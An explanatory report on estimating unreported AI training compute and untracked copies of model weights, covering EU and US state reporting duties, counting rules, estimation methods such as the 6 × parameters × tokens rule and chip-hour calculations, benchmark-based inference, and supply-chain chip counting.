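# Estimating unreported AI training compute and untracked copies of model weights

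## What is counted, and who has to report it

Outside auditors of AI developers need to establish how much computation a developer used to produce a model and where the copies of the finished model are. Legislators in the European Union and several US states use the amount of computation to decide which models come under their strictest rules. Computation correlates with what a model can do, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. It matters where the copies are because anyone who has one can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards without the developer's knowledge.

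Most of what governments and the public know about training compute and copies of model weights comes from developers. Each developer chooses how to count its compute, does the counting itself, and reports only if the total exceeds a legal threshold. If the total falls below the threshold, whether or not the developer counted honestly, the regulator receives no figure to question. A developer can report stolen weights only if it notices the theft, which it may not, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

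### The units

Current AI models consist mainly of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. During a training run, chips process text, images or other data, measure how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones, and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating this for weeks or months. The resulting numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model with suitable software and hardware. Developers train models in stages. Pre-training on a very large body of data builds general ability, and fine-tuning on smaller, selected data adapts it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

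The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to produce a model, counted under a stated rule. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of operations per second.

Auditors often express a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A chip with twice the H100's peak performance counts as two. The H100's peak is about 989 trillion operations per second, but no chip sustains its peak because chips spend some time waiting for data or for other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that goes into the operations being counted. Assuming 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s need about 23 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and nearly eight months to perform 10²⁶, the two main legal thresholds.

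Compute can be missing from the record for different reasons. Undisclosed compute is compute that the developer has not made public, which is often lawful. Unreported compute is compute that the developer was required to report to a regulator but did not, perhaps because of a miscount. Concealed compute is compute that the developer has deliberately hidden. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they go on the market, so a company could train a very large model for internal research and quite possibly have no duty to report it to EU regulators, as long as it never supplied the model in the EU.

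### Duties to report compute

The EU's AI Act goes furthest, because it requires developers to report a compute figure to a regulator. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how notification works, though only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers should estimate the cumulative total before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate passes the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the FLOP total to two significant figures and explaining how they estimated it. They may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite passing the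 threshold, but the burden of proof is theirs.

A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its usage throughout the model's life, but reports nothing in the meantime. If a provider fails to give a required notification, the Commission can designate the model itself and impose a fine, a power it has had since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But to do either, the Commission must first learn of the model some other way, and an outside estimate is one of the few available.

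California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than that amount, according to the unofficial copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). A developer releasing such a model must publish a report with the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to give the model's total training compute, so an outsider learns at most that the developer puts it above 10²⁶. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, considering, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who falls under them.

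New York's RAISE Act will add little on this point when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's client alert. The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) has the same 10²⁶ threshold as California's law and nearly the same wording on what counts toward it. Large developers must also file a statement giving their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The statement again doesn't have to include a compute figure, although a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may add reporting requirements by rule.

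Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it is the first in the country to require independent third-party safety audits. The auditors will report on whether a developer has substantially complied with the law, which is different from recalculating how much compute the developer used for training.

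The federal government once planned to get the figures from cloud companies rather than developers. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. The interim test covered models that needed more than 10²⁶ operations and were trained in a single data centre, on machines with fast networking and a combined theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. That capacity corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s at peak, so a run of the same size on half as many chips, taking twice as long, would not have met the test.

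A cloud company can be a useful second source of evidence about a customer's compute use, even if it doesn't know what the customer is doing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of cloud firms as intermediaries in AI regulation, proposes "compute accounting", in which the provider estimates how much compute each customer has consumed. That total is an upper bound on any one of the customer's runs on that provider's machines. If a customer spreads a run over several clouds, the upper bound is the sum of the totals from all of them.

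President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. Under his Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, developers may voluntarily give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that coverage depends on a classified test of a model's cyber capabilities, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The FRONTIER Act, which would set a federal threshold of 10²⁶, was still a bill in late November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the bill's sponsors as rewriting it so that stronger state laws would survive.

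### Duties to report stolen or lost weights

The statutory duties concerning copies are much weaker than they first appear. The first item on California's list of "critical safety incidents" is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer has 15 days from discovery to report such an incident. If a thief copies the weights and only stores them on a server, the developer does not have to report the theft under that clause. The theft becomes reportable if it later leads to death or injury, or if it falls under another heading, such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

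New York has the same condition and a shorter deadline, 72 hours. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the 2026 amendment replaced, was much broader. It would have required developers to report theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release, unauthorised access or "escape" of the weights within 72 hours if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This duty could have applied to a stolen copy before anybody had used it.

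Illinois's law may fall between the two. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lists "certain" unauthorised access to weights among the reportable incidents, so whether a theft must be reported depends on what "certain" covers. The reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Whether a theft without further harm counts as a serious incident depends on Article 55 of the EU AI Act and the code of practice that supplies its details.

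Neither California nor New York requires developers to list where copies of their model weights are kept. Large developers must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer, but not how many places hold them. Both states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. People outside government will see anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

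### The counting rule

An estimate of a model's training compute depends on which operations are counted. The final training run clearly counts. It is less clear whether to include crashed runs, the small experiments used to choose the design, the compute another model used to generate training text, or the compute used to train the base model the developer started from.

California and New York define the compute count in a single sentence, which covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification but doesn't mention synthetic data, failed runs or experiments. It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model has to count the original training run as its own.

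The general principle in the annex to the European Commission's guidelines is that providers should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, in particular any that directly updates its parameters. This includes compute for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even if the provider discards some of that data. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. If the model starts from existing weights, or merges several sets, the compute used to produce those weights counts too. Every operation counts equally regardless of its numerical precision, even though chips perform low-precision operations faster.

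Providers may omit compute used for evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and research that helped only through what people learned from it. They may also omit the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers in reinforcement learning, and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The list doesn't name pre-training runs that the developer abandons and never builds on, but these seem to fit under research that helped only through what people learned.

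All this applies to the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. One model can therefore have two correct totals under the same guidelines.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the technical compute a developer spends upstream of the finished system, including discarded branches, because a narrow definition invites companies to move work outside it. Their main worry is distillation, since a developer can train a large "teacher" model, use its outputs to train a smaller model with little compute, and report only the smaller model's compute. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was partly distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 left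 out the cost of R1.

Casper and colleagues compared their principles with the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted the compute used to train the teacher model. The final guidelines count only the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, and only if those outputs are private. For a large teacher, that can be a small part of the total compute.

On other points their rule is more lenient. It would exempt work done solely to reduce risks to society, such as fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify the exemption to an auditor. Under the Commission's annex, that fine-tuning counts because it updates the parameters. Their rule would also leave out the compute used to produce openly available models and data, unless the same developer had released them shortly before, say within six months.

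An invented model shows how much hangs on the choice. Suppose that a developer spends the following, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, so that the EU threshold stands at 10:

| Activity | Spent | Counted by the European Commission | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for capability | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Private synthetic data, discarded samples included | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
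| Pre-training run abandoned and not reused | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the developer's own teacher model | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Red-teaming for dangerous capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15.3 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

The developer owes no notification under the first rule but is 50% over the threshold under the second, even with honest reporting and accurate measurement. Which rule gives the higher total can also change. If a developer starts from another organisation's open model, trained with 8 units of compute, and adds 3 units of its own, the annex's rule on existing weights gives 11 and Casper and colleagues' rule gives 3, although the Commission has separate provisions for companies that modify someone else's model.

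Reported figures are also subject to measurement error. The European Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The true value for the 7.5 in the table could therefore be as high as 9.75, which is still under the threshold. But any estimate between about 7.7 and 10 is below the threshold and compatible with a true value above it. For example, a provider that estimates 8 could have a true value of 10.4 and still be within the permitted margin, so an auditor who arrives at 10.4 has not shown that the provider exceeded that margin.

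The broader rule seems to suit an outside auditor better. Chips and electricity meters record abandoned and successful runs in the same way, so subtracting the abandoned ones takes inside knowledge. The objection is that wasted compute adds nothing to a model's abilities, so a clumsy developer would cross the threshold sooner than a skilful one with an equally capable model. There is also no clean way to divide the compute used for basic research among the many models that benefit from it, and Casper and colleagues concede that this is a grey area.

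They propose handling the grey areas with an itemised report that gives, for each activity, a description, the calculation, the resulting figure and the grounds for any estimate or exemption. An auditor could then recompute the total under whichever rule the law prescribes, and see which line differs from an outside estimate. An EU notification, by contrast, has to contain only the total and an explanation of the method.

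## Estimating the compute of a single training run

To check a developer's total or fill in a missing one, an auditor can count the arithmetic operations that the model's design and training data require. The auditor can also calculate how many operations the chips could have done while they were running, then multiply by utilisation, the share of that capacity actually used. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses both methods for its public database of notable AI models. According to its *Estimation*, Epoch AI prefers the first method whenever it has the inputs, because the second usually involves a guess at utilisation. If the developer has disclosed neither the design nor the chip time, the auditor has to infer the compute from how the finished model behaves, which leads to much larger errors.

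### Counting operations

For language models the count reduces to a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the learned numbers in the weights, and tokens are the words or parts of words that make up the training text.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training requires per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, they calculate how the parameters should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, an older guide, explains that this takes two calculations per layer, each with about as many operations as the layer's forward pass. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other finds how it depends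 on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs. Together they add four operations per parameter. The chips also apply the changes, but only once per batch of text, which can hold tens of millions of tokens, so this step hardly affects the total.

The token count must include repeated tokens, so a developer that goes through the same 5 trillion tokens three times has trained on 15 trillion. The operation count also depends on convention. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but some measuring software counts the pair as one, which halves the result.

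The rule also assumes that every parameter is used in arithmetic, but the chip only looks up entries in the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. The resulting error matters in small models. For the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, Epoch AI counts layer by layer and gets 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Multiplying all 213 million parameters by 6 and by the number of tokens gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, over a third too much, mostly because 62 million of the parameters are in lookup tables. These tables are a much smaller share of models with many billions of parameters.

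Sparse models need a larger correction. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, and the rule then needs only the active parameters, the ones that a token uses. A good test case is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, because DeepSeek disclosed the inputs to both methods. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the count is

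6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

or about a third of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give 6 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold.

The rule leaves out part of attention, the mechanism in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text. Epoch AI's table of layer types includes the missing term. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each, and it trained on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, with an average of half the sequence preceding each token. Attention therefore adds about 31 billion operations per token to the rule's 222 billion, for a total of 253 billion. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by DeepSeek's own engineers, gives about 250 billion,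 so the correction explains nearly all of the difference between the rule's estimate and the published figure.

Zhao and colleagues give the same quantity for three other models, in billions of operations per token. Their figures show how far off the rule of thumb can be at this sequence length.

| Model | Active parameters | Rule of thumb | Zhao and colleagues | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
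| DeepSeek-V2 | 21 billion | 126 | 155 | +23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 222 | 250 | +13% |
| Qwen 72B | 72 billion | 432 | 394 | −9% |
| Llama 405B | 405 billion | 2,430 | 2,448 | +1% |

The last two are "dense" models, in which every parameter is active. It isn't clear why Qwen is lower than the rule predicts, though lookup tables may explain part of the difference. The rule is least accurate for the sparse models, probably because they have few active parameters for the amount of attention they perform.

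The correction for attention becomes large when the training texts are long. After pre-training, DeepSeek trained V3 to handle long inputs in two phases of 1,000 steps each, first with sequences of 32,000 tokens and then with 128,000. The batch sizes in the technical report imply about 63 billion tokens per phase, so the two phases together used less than 1% as many tokens as pre-training. But at 128,000 tokens, attention alone takes nearly a trillion operations per token, more than four times the rule of thumb's estimate for all operations. With attention included, the two phases took about 10²³ FLOP, almost four times the uncorrected figure. They used 4.5% as many chip hours as pre-training, which is closer to the corrected compute share of about 3% than to the uncorrected 1%. An auditor who applied the rule to a model with a lot of long-text training would underestimate the total, unless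 the developer had used one of the newer attention designs that skip most of the comparisons between tokens.

### Counting chip time

The second formula needs no knowledge of the model's design:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak rate × utilisation

Epoch AI illustrates this method with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. The developer disclosed that training the largest version took roughly 2,500 days of work by one V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI had to assume the arithmetic precision and the utilisation. It used 16-bit arithmetic, at which the V100's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation, which gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

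The number format can affect a compute estimate more than utilisation does, because a chip's peak rate is higher at lower precision. MedBERT's developers used one V100 for a week to train their medical language model but did not report the precision. Epoch AI says the missing detail could change the estimate by a factor of four.

Utilisation varies less, but still considerably. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical of large distributed runs. Its older guide lists individual cases, from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and a reported 62% for the Google software used to train LaMDA. If an auditor has an accurate count of chip-hours and knows the number format, but assumes 40% utilisation, the true compute is probably within a factor of about 1.6 of the estimate.

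Chips can also perform more operations than the first formula counts. The backward pass needs intermediate results from each layer of the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. Engineers often have the chips discard some of these results and calculate them again, which is called recomputation. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform 8 operations per parameter and token instead of 6, a third more, and the finished model is the same. The usual measure of utilisation leaves out the extra two, so it gives 36% for a cluster working at 48% of its peak. An auditor who compares activity counters on the chips with a developer's count has to allow for recomputation before treating the difference as missing compute.

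DeepSeek recomputed much less than that. It repeated the normalisation steps, which take little compute, and some of the projections inside attention, which add around 3% based on the model's published dimensions. V3 also had a small extra module that learned to predict one more token ahead, which adds another 4% or 5%.

Reinforcement learning needs its own calculation. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes only forward passes, or 2 operations per active parameter per token. Training on an attempt takes the usual 6. An attempt that the developer trains on once therefore takes 8 operations per active parameter per token, and a discarded attempt takes 2, so the auditor has to know both how much text the model generated and how much the developer trained on. Zhao and colleagues explain that when a model generates one token at a time, the chips spend most of their time fetching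 data from memory. If an auditor using the chip-time method assumes the 30% to 50% utilisation used for pre-training, the estimate for this phase will be too high, perhaps by a lot.

Sometimes a developer or a newspaper publishes only a sum of money. DeepSeek's budget of $5.576 million for V3 is easy to convert to compute, because dividing it by the assumed rental price of $2 per chip hour gives 2.788 million chip hours. Other figures are harder to convert. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) estimated that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the share of its value used up in the training run, plus the electricity, came to $40 million. If a report gives "the cost of GPT-4" without defining it, the implied compute could be off by a factor of 20. Even for the training run alone, costs based on rental prices were on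 average about twice as high as those based on depreciation and electricity.

### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip hours for pre-training on the H800, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same peak rate as the H100, 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. At that rate, the chips could have performed 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the reported hours. The count of 3.3 × 10²⁴ is 35% of that, which is inside the typical range, so the two disclosures are consistent.

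The percentage depends on whether the calculation uses the rule of thumb or the fuller count of 250 billion operations per token. It also depends on which peak rate is used, because DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the chip is in theory twice as fast.

| Operations counted | Peak rate | Counted | Available at peak | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 16-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 35% |
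| Attention included | 16-bit | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 39% |
| Rule of thumb | 8-bit | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 17% |
| Attention included | 8-bit | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 20% |

An outsider who had only the chip hours and assumed 30% to 50% utilisation would estimate 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak, a range that contains the right answer. Using the 8-bit peak would give 5.7 to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is too high and almost reaches the EU threshold, even though that peak seems the more careful choice for an 8-bit run. Typical utilisation rates come mainly from 16-bit training and don't apply to 8-bit training. DeepSeek's utilisation was lower partly because it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to move data between chips.

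This comparison limits how far a developer could have understated its tokens, provided that the reported chip hours are right. If DeepSeek had really used twice as many tokens in the same chip hours, its utilisation would have been 78%, higher than any rate on Epoch AI's list. At 62%, the highest rate listed for training at scale, the true count would be about 1.6 times the one that DeepSeek's figures imply.

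But the hours may not be independent of the token count. DeepSeek also states that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip hours, and 180,000 times 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. DeepSeek may well have calculated the total by multiplying this rate by the number of tokens, rather than by adding up hours from the cluster's logs. In that case an understated token count would have lowered both estimates equally, so utilisation would still have come out at 35%. A total calculated from the rate might also leave out hours lost to crashes and restarts, although DeepSeek says it never had to go back to an earlier saved version. An auditor should ask for the scheduler's records, which list when each job ran and on how many chips.

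The 2.664 million hours cover pre-training only. DeepSeek gives another 119,000 for the long-text phases and 5,000 for everything after them, and says its figures exclude earlier research and test runs. Its report describes three sets of test runs, covering predicting two tokens at once, spreading work among the experts, and 8-bit arithmetic. In each set, the engineers trained a small and a large model with and without the technique, each on between 0.5 and 1.3 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, these twelve published runs alone come to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of the final run, assuming none of them served as the baseline for more than one test.

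Cottier and colleagues estimated that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run (90% range), including experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. For V3 this would mean a total between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether it exceeds 10²⁵ could depend on which compute is counted. The range is based on evidence about three models of the same generation (GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM) and Meta's computing infrastructure. It may be out of date because all of this evidence is from before developers spent heavily on reinforcement learning.

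### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Developers of most leading closed models don't disclose parameters, tokens or chip hours. Test scores give some evidence of a model's training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to score better. Epoch AI collects models whose compute and scores on many benchmarks are known, and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the closed model's scores. To check the fit, it holds back some of the scores and sees whether the estimates still make sense.

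The method works badly near the top of a curve. On a benchmark where a tenfold increase in compute raises the score from 50% to 90%, going from 50% to 53% takes 13% more compute, but going from 95% to 98% takes 2.7 times the compute. A few faulty questions, or a few that the model saw in training, can therefore greatly shift the estimate for high-scoring models, which are the ones an auditor cares about most.

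Algorithmic progress is a worse problem, because developers keep finding ways to get the same score from a smaller model. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compared 30 models with public weights and known sizes on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. At a fixed size, scores rose by about two percentage points a month, and size explained only about half of the variation in scores between models. Li also cites earlier work which found that capability per parameter on standard benchmarks doubled about every 3.5 months. At that pace, an auditor using a curve fitted to models from a year earlier would overstate a new model's size about elevenfold, and its compute by the same factor if the amount of training data hadn't changed. Epoch AI reduces this bias by fitting only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used models at least about as efficient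 as Meta's Llama 3 family. But this method requires a judgment of how efficient a closed model is, and the developer hasn't published the information needed to make it.

Distillation also pushes the estimate up. DeepSeek says distillation from R1 notably improved V3's reasoning, so V3's scores partly reflect the compute that went into R1. Reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and programming also raises scores on those subjects faster than pre-training would, so a curve fitted to models with little reinforcement learning will overestimate the amount of pre-training.

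An auditor also can't use an estimate from benchmark scores to argue that a model is surprisingly capable for its compute, because the estimate assumes that the model is as capable as its compute would predict. Epoch AI excludes these estimates from its own studies of compute and performance for that reason.

### Inferring size from price and speed

The chips have to read the model's active parameters from memory to generate each token. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same equipment, so an outsider who knows the equipment can estimate the model's size from its speed or price per token. Li puts the uncertainty at a factor of two or more, because the estimate depends on the type of chip, how many requests the operator processes together, the precision of the stored weights and the software.

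A factor of two seems optimistic if the equipment is unknown. Zhao and colleagues calculated the theoretical top speed of DeepSeek-V3 on two kinds of hardware. It was 67 tokens per second with chips connected by ordinary data-centre networking, and about 1,200 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips through much faster links. The speeds differ by a factor of 18 for the same model, though nobody had tested the second figure in practice. Developers also use techniques that draft several tokens at once and then verify them, which makes a model look smaller than it is. Prices have the further problem of including a profit margin or a subsidy.

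Even a perfect estimate from speed would give only one of the two numbers that the counting formula needs. Speed depends on the number of active parameters, which is the parameter count the formula uses, but it doesn't reveal the number of training tokens. A small model trained on 30 trillion tokens runs exactly as fast as one of the same design trained on 3 trillion. Speed also doesn't reveal the compute used for reinforcement learning or for a teacher model.

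### Inferring size from factual recall

Li's own method relies on the idea that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but must store a fact such as the year an obscure museum opened, and storage takes parameters. Earlier research found that models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter. Li therefore wrote 1,400 questions on subjects such as founding years and the specialities of little-known computer scientists, sorted them into seven levels of obscurity, and later dropped 89 that were ambiguous or wrong. He measured the share that each of 93 open models answered correctly. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share. To estimate the size of a closed model, he gives it the same questions and uses this relationship to calculate the size that matches its score.

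Li tested the method by leaving out each open model in turn and predicting its size from the other 92. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the truth, and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% range extends a factor of 3.2 in either direction. Some errors were much larger. The method's estimate was about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, seven times the actual number, and 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

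The method's main advantage is that algorithmic progress hardly affects it. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Refusals lower the size estimate, because Li scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level of obscurity, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, declined 15%. The newer model scored 21.5 points lower overall, which would make it 22 times smaller according to the line Li fitted to open models. Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds. He also found that changing the penalty for wrong answers could change the estimates for a vendor's models by a factor of two or three, while barely affecting how well the line fitted the open models.

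His estimates for some closed models, in trillions of parameters, show how wide the ranges are:

| Model | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, with extended reasoning) | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2.0 | 0.6 to 6.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 3.5 | 1.1 to 11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 4.7 | 1.5 to 15.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.75 |

The figure for Opus 4.8 is almost certainly too low, because Li estimated about 1.3 trillion for Opus 4.6 and attributes the drop to refusals. The figures above one trillion are extrapolations, because very few open models are that large, and Li warns that their true ranges are wider than those shown.

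Li is the sole author of this preprint, which he has already revised once. A coding agent did much of the experimental work and writing under his direction. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post by two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the scoring in an earlier version didn't match its description. Commenters on the post raised objections that the revision doesn't settle. One expected the method to increasingly underestimate newer models, because developers have little commercial reason to train on very obscure facts when synthetic data and reinforcement learning bring better returns. Another wondered whether it would overestimate models distilled from a larger teacher. The reply was that distilling from a large model doesn't increase a small model's capacity for facts, which seems right about capacity. Someone could test for overestimation on open models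 with known teachers.

Converting parameters to compute widens the range again. Recall depends more on a model's total parameters than on its active ones, so the auditor also has to guess the active share and the number of training tokens. Suppose that between 5.5% and 9% of Grok 4's parameters are active, as in DeepSeek's V3 and V2, and that xAI pre-trained it on 15 to 30 trillion tokens. Combining the lowest values, including the lowest parameter estimate, gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training, and combining the highest gives about 10²⁶. The range for GPT-5 is almost the same. The bottom of Grok 4's range is below the EU threshold and the top is at California's. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning, which adds almost nothing to the facts a model knows. Recall is therefore better evidence that a model is large than that its developer used a reportable amount of compute.

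### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch AI gives each entry in its database one of three grades and defines each grade as a 90% range. The last column shows these ranges for a hypothetical estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold.

| Grade | Factor either way | Typical case | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | Chips and time disclosed, utilisation assumed | 6.7 × 10²⁴ to 6 × 10²⁵ |
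| Likely | 10 | Number format also unknown, as with MedBERT | 2 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware not disclosed, as with GPT-4 | 6.5 × 10²³ to 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The whole range lies above 10²⁵ only if the central estimate is more than 3 × 10²⁵ for a Confident entry, 10²⁶ for a Likely one and 3.1 × 10²⁶ for a Speculative one. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training time or hardware, so Epoch AI's estimate relies on secondhand reports of both. A closed model, including one released in 2026, would normally get the same grade as GPT-4 if the auditor can only guess a credible range for these inputs.

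Epoch AI's grades can understate how precisely a model's training compute is known. Each model gets a single grade for compute, parameters and dataset size together, based on whichever is the most uncertain. Even a model whose developer has published everything is graded only "Confident", nominally within a factor of three, although DeepSeek-V3's simple and corrected counts differ by just 13%. The database also lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so an auditor has to add it to the main figure before comparing an entry with a legal total, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

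If a developer disclosed inputs as good as DeepSeek's, an auditor could plausibly test its declared figure against the 30% margin that the European Commission allows. A declared total would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 31 to fall outside the range of a Speculative estimate. Epoch AI narrows such estimates where it can with evidence about the developer's computing resources, since a company can't have used more chip time than it had.

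## Counting the chips an organisation or country holds

An auditor who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most compute it could have used. One H100 running at its 16-bit peak for a year performs about 3.1 × 10²² operations. A company with fewer than about 320 H100s therefore can't reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, and one with fewer than about 3,200 can't reach California's 10²⁶. If the company trains in 8-bit arithmetic, these chip counts fall to about 160 and 1,600.

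For the largest developers, the same calculation rules out very little. At 50% utilisation, 600,000 H100s would take about four days to perform 10²⁶ operations, and each of the five leading developers probably had at least that many at the end of 2025. An auditor can still compare the limit with the total work these developers have declared. But the auditor needs a count of all the chips a company can use, including rented ones, and few companies publish one.

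### Records along the supply chain

Chips are easiest to count where they are made, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce AI treaties, notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Further down the supply chain, there are more companies and the records are worse.

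| Step | Main record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers, the silicon discs that become processors | Factory output and orders | How many processors work, and who will buy them |
| Packaging | Capacity and orders | Who will buy the finished chips |
| High-bandwidth memory | Sales by the three makers | Stockpiles and smuggled memory |
| Chip sales | Designers' revenue reports | The mix of models, and often the final buyer |
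| Server makers | Shipping and customs records | False labels and resale |
| Buyers | Company filings, disclosed power capacity | How much of the spending went on AI chips |
| Cloud tenants | Cloud companies' billing records, rarely public | Who is behind a customer account |

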